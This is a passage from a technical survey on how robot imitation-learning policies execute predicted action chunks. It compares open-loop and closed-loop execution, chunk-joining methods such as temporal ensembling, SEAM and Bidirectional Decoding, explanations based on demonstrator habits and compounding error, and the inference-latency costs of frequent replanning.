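Unscrewing a bottle cap requires a grip, a twist and a release in one continuous motion. When the robots in *REACT* executed only 10 of the 50 predicted actions, the gripper reached the cap but didn't turn it before the actions ran out. The next image looked almost the same as the previous one, so the policy predicted another approach and grip, and the robot kept returning to the cap without completing the twist. Both robot models tested had a 0% success rate, compared with 36% and 57% when they executed full chunks.

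Repeated attempts can also move the gripper into a position that no demonstration shows. The policy then predicts the next chunk from an unfamiliar image, and the robot may still be in that position at the following query because it executes only ten of the chunk's actions. This is consistent with Goyal's finding that replanning rarely reduced an error. Pauses in the demonstrations can cause similar loops.

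In this failure, a new image helps little because it does not show how far the skill has progressed. A full chunk contains both the grip and the twist, so a robot that executes all of it reaches the twist without having to recognise from an image when to start it.

### Successive chunks follow different routes

Suppose an obstacle blocks the direct path, and half of the demonstrations pass it on the left and half on the right. The robot has to move D = 8 steps sideways to clear the obstacle, and until it does, the policy picks a side at random at each query. If the robot executes s = 8 steps per query, the first chunk takes it clear of the obstacle. With s = 1, it may move one step left, one step right and one step left again, and these moves largely cancel out.

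Such a random walk, in moves of s steps, needs $(D/s)^2$ moves on average to get D steps away from its starting point. Each move takes s control steps, so the average total is

$$\left(\frac{D}{s}\right)^2 s=\frac{D^2}{s}.$$

The robot clears the obstacle after an average of 64 steps with s = 1, 16 steps with s = 4 and 8 steps with s = 8. A well-trained policy should do better, because once the robot is a little to the left, most demonstrations from there continue left. In the runs that Chi and colleagues show, a diffusion policy stayed on one side of the T-shaped block, while an earlier policy called BeT failed to commit to a side.

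A policy can also choose more consistently if its input shows what the robot has just been doing. *IntentVLA* (2026) compares the actions that successive chunks predict for the same moment, in scenes where one image fits several intentions. Adding recent images to the input reduced the disagreement between chunks in all 12 tasks.

### The motion jerks at the join

Two chunks can follow the same route and still not fit together. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, distinguish a position gap, where the new chunk continues in the same direction from a slightly different place, from a reversal, where it goes back the way the robot came. They measured the jerk at step t as

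$$j_t=\|a_{t+1}-2a_t+a_{t-1}\|.$$

If the old chunk ends with target positions of 11 and 12 mm, the jerk is 0 when the new chunk starts at 13 mm and 2 when it starts at either 15 or 11 mm. The measure therefore detects a bad join but doesn't distinguish a gap from a reversal.

Zhan and colleagues ran π0.5 on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tabletop tasks, with H = 50 and s = 10. The jerk averaged 0.195 at the joins between chunks and 0.094 within them. Li and colleagues point out in their study of VLA execution that a shorter execution horizon makes joins more frequent. Inference latency can make each join worse.

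Jerk at the joins between chunks caused few failures in these simulated tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 94.8% of episodes without correction, and a method that more than halved the jerk raised this only to 95.1%. Jerk can matter more on a real robot. In the rice test in *REACT*, a policy that computed each new chunk while the arm was still moving never succeeded, and it often spilled the rice by tilting the container too abruptly.

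### Why shorter execution is not enough

Both very short and very long open-loop stretches can reduce a policy's success rate. In *Unpacking the Individual Components of Diffusion Policy*, Yuan (2024) removed parts of the method one at a time on eight simulated tasks, using policies that received exact positions instead of images. Success averaged 68% when the robot executed the first few predicted actions per query, which is the standard arrangement, 49% when it executed only one, and 56% when it executed all of them.

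Results varied widely between tasks. A robot hand opened a door in 95% of attempts with the standard arrangement but in 46% with single actions. When the hand had to move a ball to a target, success fell from 64% to 11% with full chunks. Single actions did better only at hammering a nail, succeeding in 27% of attempts against 17%. Yuan attributes this to the need for quick responses.

*REACT* repeated the comparison with a large VLA and real robots. The table also includes a policy trained to predict only ten actions and the paper's own method, rolling denoising.

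| How the robot ran π0.5 | Simulation, standard scenes | Six real tasks | Pouring rice | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 50, s = 50 | 37.4% | 58.7% | 3% | 1,505 ms |
| H = 50, s = 10 | 33.7% | 35.9% | 33% | 768 ms |
| H = 10, s = 10 | 10.9% | 21.0% | 0% | 772 ms |
| Rolling denoising, 10 actions per update | 44.9% | 64.8% | 63% | 734 ms |

Executing 10 actions at a time instead of 50 helped in the rice test, where the scene changed during a chunk, but hurt on the six ordinary real tasks. With 180 attempts per method, the loss there is too large to be chance. The small loss in simulation could be chance, and it combines opposite effects on different tasks, since success at pressing a stapler fell from 58% to 22% while success at turning a switch rose from 17% to 34%. Jerk in simulation also more than doubled.

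The policy trained on short chunks (H = 10) did even worse. It never learned how the later stages of a skill follow from the earlier ones, so it repeated its attempts near contact even more often. Li's best variant in the previous section also output only short chunks, but it learned from reward estimates for long ones. A cloned policy has no such estimates and learns only from the actions it is trained to predict.

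### Refining a chunk while the robot executes it

Rolling denoising keeps the 50-action plan but lets new images change it. Normally, π0.5 uses the same image in every pass that refines random numbers into actions. In rolling denoising, the 50 actions form five blocks of ten, each at a different stage of refinement. At every update,

1. the network refines all five blocks by one pass, using the newest image available;
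2. the first block, which has now had five passes, goes to the robot;
3. the other blocks move forward one place, and a block of random numbers joins the end.

Every executed action therefore depends on five successive images. When the scene changes, upcoming blocks can still adapt, but those closer to execution have fewer passes left. The plan also can't easily switch to another route, because four of its five blocks carry over from one update to the next.

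The rice result supports this explanation more clearly than the other gains do. On the six ordinary real tasks, the improvement from 58.7% with full open-loop chunks to 64.8% could be due to chance. Part of the improvement in simulation may come from the different training procedure that rolling denoising requires, which also helps the policy learn faster. On three simulated tasks, the new policy was as successful after 15,000 training steps as the ordinary one was after 30,000. The researchers tested only π0.5 and trained each policy once.

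### Averaging overlapping chunks

Temporal ensembling, with which Zhao and colleagues averaged ACT's overlapping chunks, removes the joins but also makes the robot slow to respond. With their weights of exp(−mi), counted from the oldest prediction, the newest n of H overlapping chunks have a combined share of

$$\frac{e^{-m(H-n)}-e^{-mH}}{1-e^{-mH}}.$$

With ACT's H = 100 and the usual m = 0.01, the prediction from the newest image gets 0.6% of the weight in the averaged action. If an object suddenly moves, predictions from images taken since the move have only 6% of the weight after ten steps, or 0.2 seconds at ACT's 50 steps a second, and 38% after a full second. A smaller m makes new images affect the action faster, but even with m = 0 these predictions have only 10% of the weight after ten steps.

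Averaging also requires the predictions to be variations on one plan. If an old chunk moves the gripper 10 mm to the left of an obstacle and a new one moves it 10 mm to the right, their average leads straight into the obstacle, a motion found in neither chunk nor any demonstration.

Ensembling has had mixed results. It raised ACT's success by 3.3 percentage points and helped a simple network that predicts chunks, but it hurt a method that retrieves actions from the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out a network's prediction errors, which retrieved actions don't have. Smooth motion also appears to be an unreliable sign of a good plan. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, Zhan and colleagues found that ensembling gave the smoothest motion of all the methods they compared, with a jerk of 0.031 at the joins between chunks, but cut success from 94.8% to 82.7%.

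### Steering the new chunk towards the old one

Other methods make the policy generate a new chunk that fits the old one, instead of averaging the two. When π0.5 has predicted 50 actions and the robot has executed 10, the remaining 40 already describe the next motion. After every refinement pass, Zhan and colleagues' SEAM method pulls the first 20 actions of the new chunk towards these unexecuted actions. The pull is weak at first, when the new chunk is still mostly random, and in the last pass it closes a fifth of the remaining distance. SEAM reduced jerk at the joins between chunks by 28%. The success rate was 95.7% with SEAM and 94.8% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

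*Real-time chunking* (RTC) also generates the new chunk as a continuation of the old one, but it uses gradients computed through the policy network. It reduced jerk further, to 0.090, but lengthened the refinement passes by 22%, compared with about 1% for SEAM. *ChunkFlow* (2026) instead blends overlapping chunks by a fixed rule and penalizes mismatched joins during training.

These methods treat the old chunk as a good guide, which is reasonable if the scene has changed as expected. If a bowl has moved unexpectedly, the rest of the old chunk still leads to its previous position, and pulling the new actions more strongly toward that chunk delays the correction. LIBERO-10 is a poor test of this risk because its objects don't normally move unless the robot moves them.

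### What a longer execution horizon hides and reveals

Liu and colleagues analysed the conflict between consistency and reactivity by comparing two policies at the last action of a chunk. Both policies had the same context length, but one had execution horizon s and the other s + d. The policy with the shorter horizon has received d recent observations that the other has not. The policy with the longer horizon has older observations, because its chunk began earlier, and these can reveal the demonstrator's strategy or how long a pause has lasted.

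Let Δ be the expected error of the longer-horizon policy minus that of the shorter-horizon one, both measured against the demonstrator. The analysis gives

$$\alpha_{\text{recent}}-\epsilon_{\text{early}}\,(1-p_{\text{early}})\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{recent}}\,(1-p_{\text{recent}})-\alpha_{\text{early}}.$$

Each α is the benefit of seeing either the recent or the early states, and each ε is the largest error that can result from inferring those states incorrectly. Each p measures how well a policy can infer the states it has not seen. For recent states, p is a product with one factor per missing state. Each factor is the probability that the robot went where its actions should have taken it, multiplied by the probability that the policy's learned model assigns to that outcome.

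In a predictable world with a well-trained policy, $p_{\text{recent}}=1$. The right-hand side is then $-\alpha_{\text{early}}$, so the longer horizon is at least as good. Suppose instead that each action has its expected result with probability 0.9, the policy has learned this correctly, and $d = 5$. Then $p_{\text{recent}}=(0.9^2)^5$, or about 0.35, and the formula guarantees an advantage for the longer horizon only if the early information is worth more than 0.65 times $\epsilon_{\text{recent}}$. With a probability of 0.99 per action, this threshold falls to about 0.1 times $\epsilon_{\text{recent}}$.

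A small simulation tested this prediction. A demonstrator moves along a line of eleven positions and pauses for five steps in the middle. Some forward moves fail at random. The table shows how far the learned pauses were from the demonstrator's, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Execution horizon | No moves fail | 20% of moves fail | 40% of moves fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 4.03 | 1.43 | 0.36 |
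| s = 3 | 2.07 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| s = 5 | 1.54 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| s = 7 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| s = 10 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 1.11 |

The best horizon falls from ten to five to one as the noise increases. The inequalities compare how well two policies match the demonstrator at one step, given the information they share. They don't describe compounding error, because they leave out how each policy's earlier errors change the states it reaches.

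### Bidirectional Decoding

Bidirectional Decoding replans at every step but tries to stay on the route it has already chosen. It changes only how the robot uses a trained policy, so it needs no new training. At each step, the procedure of Liu and colleagues is as follows:

1. Draw 16 chunks from the trained policy and 16 from an early, poorly trained version of it.
2. Measure each chunk's distance from the chunk selected at the previous step. The weight halves with each step into the future, so the next three or four actions matter most.
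3. From each policy, keep the three chunks closest to the previous selection as references.
4. Score each chunk from the trained policy by its distance from the previous selection, plus its average distance from the good references, minus its average distance from the poor ones. Select the chunk with the lowest score and execute its first action.

Comparing each chunk with the previous selection prevents most accidental changes of route. If the policy goes left or right with equal probability, a single sample switches sides half the time, but with 16 samples the chance that none continues on the old side is one in 65,536. This comparison could also preserve a bad plan. Comparing chunks with the references counteracts this by favouring those that are typical of the trained policy and unlike the mistakes of the poorly trained one.

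To see how controller noise affects the choice between open and closed loop, the researchers ran VQ-BeT, a transformer-based policy, on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block and disturbed each action it executed. The disturbances were larger for larger actions and similar from one step to the next, so they cancelled more slowly than independent errors would.

| Noise level | Open loop | Open loop with Bidirectional Decoding | Closed loop | Closed loop with Bidirectional Decoding |
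|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 66.1% | 48.9% | 54.4% |
| 1.0 | 26.9% | 31.4% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.0% | 16.0% | 29.5% | 31.7% |

Open-loop execution did 15 percentage points better than closed-loop execution without noise, but more than 16 points worse at the highest noise level. Noise also harmed closed-loop rollouts, but less. Bidirectional Decoding, which selects consistent samples, helped at every noise level. Without noise, however, it recovered only about a third of what closed-loop execution had lost, so its closed-loop version still did worse than ordinary open-loop chunks.

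The researchers also tested a faster form of temporal ensembling, which gives the new prediction half the weight. It raised closed-loop success from 48.9% to 52.6% without noise but lowered it from 29.5% to 18.4% at the highest noise level. They suspect that noise makes successive chunks more likely to follow different strategies, so averaging them does more harm.

On seven simulated tasks with diffusion policies, Bidirectional Decoding achieved a relative improvement of 32% over plain closed-loop rollouts, and 46% when combined with averaging. But success rates started low, rising from 12% to 58% at lifting a cube and from 22% to 64% in a kitchen task. Chi and colleagues had reported 96% or more on both tasks with diffusion policies that they trained for longer and ran with their usual open-loop stretches. Bidirectional Decoding recovers much of the performance lost by resampling at every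 step, but these results don't establish that closed-loop execution is better for those tasks.

The case for Bidirectional Decoding is stronger when objects move. In one test, a person moved a cup while a robot arm tried to place an object in it, and Bidirectional Decoding succeeded about as often as it did with a still cup. In another, a string pulled a cup away as the arm tried to pick it up. Open-loop chunks often failed to reach the cup, closed-loop sampling made the arm jitter, and averaging often produced a weak grasp. Bidirectional Decoding succeeded at least twice as often as any of these methods, although each method had only 20 attempts per condition.

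The method can select only from the chunks the policy proposes. If a cube sits crooked in the gripper and no demonstration shows how to straighten it, all 16 chunks may be wrong, in which case choosing the most consistent one does not correct the error.

Bidirectional Decoding also takes more computing time than open-loop execution. On a desktop graphics card, one VQ-BeT query took 13.2 milliseconds with a single sample and 25.9 with 16. Because the card processes samples in parallel, 32 samples took only 26.8 milliseconds, but they raised success by just 0.2 percentage points over 16. Querying at every step adds more computing time than drawing extra samples. With 16 samples per query, Bidirectional Decoding needs about 207 milliseconds of computation for eight actions, compared with 13 milliseconds for a single open-loop chunk.

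## Experiments that compare open-loop and closed-loop execution

The success rate of a policy trained on human demonstrations usually rises and then falls as the execution horizon s increases. Zeng and colleagues call this relation the *success-horizon curve* and plot it by changing only s while keeping the task, demonstrations, network and prediction horizon fixed. Success falls because a robot that goes longer without a new image corrects its errors later. The rise is harder to explain, because a policy that replans at every step in a simulator always has the newest image. It also loses no time to the extra queries, since the simulator pauses while the network computes.

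The pattern dates to the 2023 tests of ACT and Diffusion Policy, which did not establish its cause. The ACT tests changed the number of actions predicted (H) and the number executed (s) together, so their results can't separate the benefit of predicting a long sequence from the benefit of executing it.

In later experiments, the best horizons were all about half a second. With human demonstrations and ten actions a second, Zeng and colleagues found that performance peaked at s = 6 (0.6 seconds) for assembling simulated furniture and at s = 4 or 5 (0.4 or 0.5 seconds) for pushing a T-shaped block. On four robomimic tasks, Lazzati and colleagues got better results with s = 10 (half a second) than with s = 5. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, chunks of about 25 actions worked best at 50 actions a second, or half a second per chunk. Each group tried only a few values, so the agreement is rough.

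### Changing only the demonstrator

Zeng and colleagues suspected that the human demonstrators caused the rising part of the curve. To test this, they trained diffusion policies to predict 15 actions from the two latest observations, then ran them with execution horizons from 1 to 15, using 500 test episodes per setting.

Their most detailed comparison used the furniture task, in which an arm picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. They collected 200 demonstrations from each of three demonstrators: a person, a program, and the same program with some human-like habits added. The program used the current and previous state to work out which stage of the task it had reached, then steered the gripper towards that stage's next waypoint. The policy also receives two observations, so it has all the information the program used. The modified program shifted its waypoints by amounts chosen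 before the episode, stayed in a finished stage for up to 16 steps, and repeated small alignment movements up to three times before grasping or inserting the leg.

For policies cloned from the person, success rose and then fell as s grew, as usual. Policies cloned from the plain program did best at s = 1, and their success declined almost steadily as s grew. When the habits were added to the program, the rise and fall returned. This last result is the strongest evidence in the study because the two versions of the program differ only in their habits, while a person and a program differ in many ways besides memory.

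The other three tasks were pushing the T-shaped block, fitting a gear onto a shaft so that it meshes with its neighbours, and completing four jobs in a simulated kitchen. For the block, the Markovian demonstrator was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers ran without randomness. For the gear and the kitchen, they wrote programs to serve as the Markovian demonstrators. On all three tasks, success with human demonstrations again rose and then fell as s increased, while success with Markovian demonstrations was highest at or near s = 1.

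These comparisons are more confounded than the one between the two furniture programs. The gear program added a little random noise to its actions, because perfect insertions would have given the policy too narrow a range of states to learn from. The policy also learns recovery from such noise, which favours frequent replanning. In the kitchen, the policy cloned from the program received a label with the order of the four jobs, and the policy cloned from people did not. The label was needed to make the program Markovian given the policy's inputs, but it also indicated what to do next.

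Long open-loop stretches also caused failures on tasks where nothing moves by itself. In the furniture task, most failures at high values of s came from missing the socket or from the table top sliding away during screwing. These failures were rare at low values of s, because the policy could aim again or follow the table top as it slid.

### Why short-context policies loop and hesitate

At low values of s, the policies cloned from people failed in a different way. The robot began movements that resembled parts of the demonstrations but didn't carry any of them through. In the furniture task, it hovered near the leg and repeated its alignment movements until time ran out. With the T-shaped block, it wavered between pushing the block to the right and moving around it to push it upwards. In the kitchen, it reached for the light switch, then turned abruptly towards a knob and hit it.

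Zeng and colleagues attribute this to *hidden-state aliasing*, which occurs when different histories lead to the same observation and the demonstrator's next action depends on the history. Suppose a demonstrator always holds still for ten steps before inserting the leg, and the ten images look alike. The demonstrator stays still after the first nine images and moves after the tenth. A policy that reproduces these proportions moves with probability 1/10 at each step. It waits ten steps on average, as the demonstrator does, but in 12% of attempts it waits more than 20.

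Waits of that length would rarely use up the time limit. Trained networks can do much worse because they don't reproduce the proportions faithfully. A network that always outputs the more common action never moves. Zeng and colleagues found that a policy that had completed a loop once was likely to repeat it many more times.

A policy can learn a loop that no demonstrator performed. Suppose one demonstration passes through positions A, B and C, and another passes through C, D and A. At A and C, a policy without memory has no record of which demonstration it was following, so it may circle through A, B, C and D until the episode ends.

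Open-loop execution makes such mistakes rarer. If queries fall at arbitrary moments, a particular ambiguous image coincides with a query only once in s times. A chunk that spans a whole pause avoids the problem during that pause, and a loop shorter than s steps can't trap the robot if the chunk leads out of it. But policies cloned from 1,000 demonstrations by the program with habits did best at s = 6, with 90.6% success, although that program could pause for up to 16 steps. Six-step chunks must therefore have made badly timed queries less likely without ruling them out.

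### More demonstrations and corrective data

The older explanation for the rising part of the curve is compounding error. If closed-loop rollouts do badly mainly because small errors lead to unfamiliar states, training data that covers more of those states should help closed-loop rollouts most and move the best horizon towards 1. Zeng and colleagues tested this prediction on the furniture task in two ways.

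They first varied the number of demonstrations from 100 to 1,000. With 100, even policies cloned from the plain program did best at s = 4. With 200 or more, the best horizon was 1, and further data increased the advantage of short horizons only slightly. Compounding error was therefore strong enough to justify some open-loop execution when data were scarce. This exception matters in practice because many robotics researchers still work with 50 to 100 demonstrations per task.

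Next they added corrective data with a variant of DAgger, the method from an earlier section in which a demonstrator labels states that the policy has reached. Each round had four steps:

1. Run the policy until it has failed 50 times.
2. Have a person mark the moment at which each attempt went wrong.
3. Return the simulator to that moment and let the program finish the task.
4. Add 40 of these corrections to the training data and train the policy further.

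The researchers did three rounds for each of five execution horizons and both versions of the program, so one person had to mark 1,500 failed episodes. The curve shifted slightly towards shorter horizons for policies cloned from the plain program, but didn't noticeably shift for those cloned from the program with habits. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and faulty screwing, but the endless realignment continued.

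That outcome is weaker evidence against the compounding-error explanation than it appears, because the corrections for the second group came from the program with habits and so contained the same ambiguous pauses as the original data. The test shows that more data from such a demonstrator doesn't remove the need for open-loop execution, but not how the policy would have done with corrections from a demonstrator without habits.

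Two smaller findings suggest that missing memory is not the only problem with closed-loop rollouts. On the block-pushing task, a network with separate image encoders for recent and older observations did much better at s = 1 than the standard network, although both received the same two observations and learned from the same demonstrations. The best horizon stayed at 4 or 5. The researchers suspect that the new design handled unfamiliar states better.

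They also found that low execution horizons work best with networks from earlier in training, before they have fitted the demonstrations too closely. Zeng and colleagues picked the best of five saved versions separately for each value of s. A study that tests only the final version may therefore make closed-loop rollouts look worse than they would with an earlier one.

### Acting on old observations

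Lazzati and colleagues kept the demonstrations fixed, trained diffusion policies to predict 20 actions at a time, and varied how the robot used the same trained networks. In closed-loop rollouts, the robot executed only the first action of each prediction. In chunked rollouts, it executed ten actions before querying the network again. They also ran each network as a delayed policy. With a delay of five steps, the robot executes the sixth action of the chunk predicted from the observation five steps earlier.

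On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, closed-loop rollouts succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, chunked rollouts in 89.2%, and the delayed policy in 94.0%. The delayed policy ignores the five newest images, which raised success by 25 percentage points over closed-loop rollouts.

Part of the reason is that, on held-out demonstrations, the network predicted the demonstrator's action most accurately from the image taken ten steps, or half a second, earlier. Apart from errors in learning, this couldn't happen if the demonstrator were Markovian and the state fully visible, because the current observation would contain everything that determines the action.

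The drawer-opening task shows where the advantage comes from. In one recording, the gripper reached the handle at about step 80, and the demonstrator paused before pulling. The current image and the older one predicted the action about equally well except around this pause. During the pause, the current image shows only a gripper at the handle, while an older image can show the arm still approaching and so reveal how long the pause has lasted.

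Such habits may not explain the whole benefit of chunks. If they did, chunks should help most on the tasks where the habits are strongest. For each LIBERO task, Lazzati and colleagues measured how much more accurately the best delayed policy predicted the demonstrator's actions than the closed-loop policy did. This difference was hardly related to how much chunks raised success. On several tasks the current image was as informative as an old one, yet chunks still helped considerably. However, the measure is an average over whole episodes. In the drawer task the difference was confined to a brief pause, which can decide whether an attempt succeeds without changing the average much.

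Here too, the lead of chunks over closed-loop rollouts shrank with more data, from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 31 with 25 and 20 with 50. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that open-loop execution is more useful when data are scarce.

The gap was also much smaller for π0.5. On a set of LIBERO tasks that differ in object placement, this VLA succeeded in 96.7% of closed-loop attempts and 97.8% of attempts with chunks of ten, compared with 58.1% and 91.6% for the diffusion policies. Lazzati and colleagues conjecture that the VLA did so well in closed loop partly because its training data no longer contained pauses. But π0.5 was also pretrained on far more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the pauses.

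Another experiment separated the benefit of predicting chunks from the benefit of executing them. In closed loop, a network trained to predict 20 actions did better than one trained to predict a single action. With a delay of five steps, training on chunks was not meaningfully better than training on the delayed action alone. Learning to predict long sequences therefore improves a policy's first few actions, but that can't be why acting on older observations works so well.

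### Why a mixture of delays beats a fixed one

A fixed delay was not enough on robomimic, where the policies received exact positions instead of images and learned from 200 demonstrations per task by one experienced operator. The table compares the methods, using a fixed delay of five steps on LIBERO and the better of two and four steps on robomimic.

| Task | Closed loop | Chunks, s = 10 | Fixed delay | Random delay |
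|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Move a can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Fit a square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Transport an object with two arms | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Hang up a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

In the last column, the robot picks a random delay of zero to nine steps each time it acts, then executes the action planned for the current step in the chunk predicted that many steps earlier. Its observations are 4.5 steps old on average, as with chunks of ten, but their ages come in random order. On tool hanging, this succeeded in 71.8% of attempts, compared with 36.1% for a fixed delay of four steps. The average age of the observations is about the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

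Lazzati and colleagues attribute it to *implicit ensembling*. An ensemble is a group of predictors for the same quantity, and combining them usually reduces error because their errors differ. A network trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the one before it, and so on back to the oldest, so it contains one predictor for each observation age. Executing a chunk uses each of these predictors in turn, whereas acting with a fixed delay always uses the same one.

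If this is right, a real ensemble should do better. The researchers trained five networks on the same data from different random starting weights. With chunks, the best way of combining the networks raised success on tool hanging from 75.2% to 87.6% and on the two-armed task from 12.6% to 41.5%.

The explanation is incomplete, though. Ensembles are usually combined by averaging their members. Averaging the predictions from ten successive observations gave a much smaller error on held-out robomimic demonstrations than ordinary chunks did, close to that of a real ensemble. Yet on tool hanging, the averaged policy succeeded in only 42.2% of attempts, against 71.8% with random delays. The mixture's benefit evidently doesn't come from more accurate prediction. Averaging may do harm when some predictors indicate waiting and others moving, because it produces a slow movement that no demonstrator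 made, while a random choice sometimes produces the full movement. The five networks gave mixed evidence for this, since picking one at random worked better on tool hanging but averaging worked better on the two-armed task.

The methods ranked in the same order on a real arm as in robomimic. The robot put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and placed a piece of sushi in a cup, with 50 demonstrations per task and 50 attempts per method. Closed-loop rollouts did poorly, and a fixed delay did better but generally worse than chunks. Random delays did as well as chunks or slightly better. Every method ran with one extra step of delay to leave time for computing, so even the closed-loop robot acted on a slightly old image.

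Lazzati and colleagues also tested whether the actions in a chunk need to come from a single plan. For each step of a ten-step stretch, they sampled a new chunk from the same starting observation and executed only the action for that step. Success on tool hanging was 75.2%, the same as with ordinary chunks. But their policies' predictions for any one observation clustered around one action, so the samples rarely came from different plans. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks such as pushing the T-shaped block, where successive samples may take different routes.

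The result also depends on the control rate. The experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunked ones, although treating every five actions as one unit improved the delayed policies considerably. The researchers cite evidence that people adjust visually guided movements only two to ten times a second, so at the higher rate many successive actions belong to one human decision and make sense only together.

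### Closed-loop cloning with unlimited demonstrations

All these experiments used limited data, so closed-loop rollouts might still catch up with enough data. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Seohong Park and Sergey Levine tested this with a program that generates new demonstrations throughout training. The program picks random waypoints, grasp angles, speeds and strategies, then moves the arm along a smooth curve through the waypoints. It occasionally makes a mistake and recovers. The researchers designed it to resemble human demonstrators, whose movements stay within a narrow range of paths and depend strongly on what came before.

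One experiment used two simulated tasks: placing a block at a set position and moving a tightly fitting disk from one peg to another. After every 100,000 training steps, 25,000 new episodes replaced the old ones, so the policies were not short of demonstrations. Closed-loop policies trained to predict single actions still failed almost completely, while policies that predicted and executed chunks of 25 actions performed well.

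However, it doesn't rule out compounding error, because all the episodes come from the same narrow range of paths. Even an unlimited number of episodes would cover those paths more densely but add few examples of how to return to them from outside.

The researchers next removed the program's dependence on the past by having it make a new random plan at every step. Closed-loop rollouts then performed closer to chunked ones but still did worse. They conclude that both non-Markovian behaviour and compounding error may contribute to the gap.

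Random delays also helped in this setting. On the block task, a policy with random delays of zero to nine steps performed strongly, though not as well as one that used chunks. Longer delays might have narrowed the gap further, because at 50 actions a second, nine steps last 0.18 seconds, while a chunk of 25 actions lasts half a second.

Closed-loop and open-loop execution differ much less in older collections of machine-generated demonstrations. The programs that generated them mostly vary their movements by adding random noise, which makes successive actions less dependent on each other and also takes the robot to more states off the usual path. Both explanations predict a smaller gap for such data, so this comparison can't distinguish between them.

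### The disagreement over tool hanging

The sharpest conflict concerns Markovian demonstrators. In Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging experiments, the demonstrator was Markovian, but the policies did better with some open-loop execution. Zeng and colleagues' results on four other tasks imply that s = 1 should have been best with such a demonstrator.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is the small amount of data, 50 or 100 demonstrations, which would have made compounding error unusually strong. Their furniture experiment supports this, because the best horizon was also above 1 with 100 demonstrations from the plain program, but not with 200. Tool hanging demands great precision, so the preference for open-loop execution may take more than 200 demonstrations to disappear, if it disappears at all.

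Zeng and colleagues also suggest that Zhang and colleagues could have made the demonstrations non-Markovian by keeping only the successful runs. They put the demonstrator's success rate at about 70%. Selection can have this effect when a demonstrator acts at random, as in the gust example from the section on theory, where keeping only successes links earlier actions to later events.

But the argument doesn't work for Zhang and colleagues' demonstrator, which acted without randomness. If the current state fully determines each action, removing failed runs changes which states appear in the data but not the action taken in each remaining state, so the selected demonstrations are as Markovian as the full set. The selection does remove examples from states on the way to failure. That leaves the learner with less guidance on how to act off the usual path and could make compounding error worse,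 which would support Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

The amount of data is therefore the more plausible of the two reasons. Testing this would require cloning the same demonstrator from several hundred runs and checking whether the best horizon moves to 1. The results with unlimited data in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* are a reason for doubt, because a gap remained even after the researchers removed the dependence on the past. However, those demonstrations differ importantly from Zhang and colleagues' because they came from a program that planned at random, so the same state could lead to many different actions.

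### Which explanations can hold together

Human habits and compounding error are compatible explanations, and they can reinforce each other. In Lazzati and colleagues' experiment, the closed-loop policy misjudged the pause when the gripper reached the drawer handle and left the path of the demonstrations. Its error then grew because it was in unfamiliar states and lacked recovery data. This interaction makes it hard to say how much each explanation contributes. Zeng and colleagues rank habits well above compounding error, but they compared the two directly on only one task, and their ranking holds only for 200 demonstrations or more. Zhang and colleagues accept that chunks can also keep a policy from stalling at pauses in the demonstrations.

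In Zeng and colleagues' account of looping, chunks work because the robot commits to a plan and passes through ambiguous states without querying the policy. Random delays also succeed, even though the robot then commits to no plan and makes a new choice at every step. The two findings are consistent for pauses, because an observation from before the pause shows when to move again, whether the robot uses it through a chunk or a delay. The findings may conflict where demonstrators take different routes around an obstacle. Random delays could make the robot switch sides there, and the tasks on which they matched chunks seldom offered such a choice.

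The experiments rule out both the idea that chunks help only by reducing the number of decisions and the claim that a policy always does best at s = 1 when its demonstrator is Markovian. Policies did best at s = 1 on all four tasks for which Zeng and colleagues had at least 200 demonstrations, but not on their own furniture task, which had 100, or on tool hanging.

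## What frequent replanning costs in inference time

Most of the experiments so far ran in simulators that pause while the network computes. On a real robot, a query either stops the arm or makes it act on an older image. Suppose an arm executes one action every 20 milliseconds and a query takes 100 milliseconds, an inference latency of d = 5 control steps. If the robot waits for each chunk and executes s = 10 actions from it, the arm moves for 200 milliseconds, then stands still for 100. An episode of 300 actions therefore takes 9 seconds instead of 6.

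With s = 1, the waiting robot pauses for 100 milliseconds before every 20-millisecond movement. It moves only a sixth of the time, needs 300 queries instead of 30, and takes 36 seconds to finish the same episode.

### Computing while the arm moves

Asynchronous execution removes the pauses. With s = 10, one cycle runs as follows:

1. When the robot has executed five of its current ten actions, the camera takes an image and the policy starts computing the next chunk.
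2. The robot executes the other five actions in the meantime.
3. The new chunk arrives. Its first five actions belong to the steps that have just passed, so the robot skips them and starts with the sixth.
4. Five steps later, the camera takes the next image and the cycle repeats.

The *observation age* of an action is the time between capturing the image used to compute it and starting the action. In this cycle, the first action after a switch uses an image that is 100 milliseconds old, and the tenth uses one that is 280 milliseconds old. The waiting robot's images are just as old, but its arm stays still during the query, so only the objects can change in that time.

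The average age is (s − 1)/2 + d steps in both cases, here 9.5 steps or 190 milliseconds. The robot can lower it by starting each query as soon as the previous one ends, which makes the execution horizon s = d and the average age (3d − 1)/2, here 7 steps. A shorter horizon would require a faster computer or several queries in parallel. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first asynchronous schedule lazy and the second continuous.

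| Schedule (20 ms per action, 100 ms per query) | Time in motion | Queries per second | Observation age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, s = 10 | 67% | 3.3 | 100–280 ms |
| Waiting, s = 1 | 17% | 8.3 | 100 ms |
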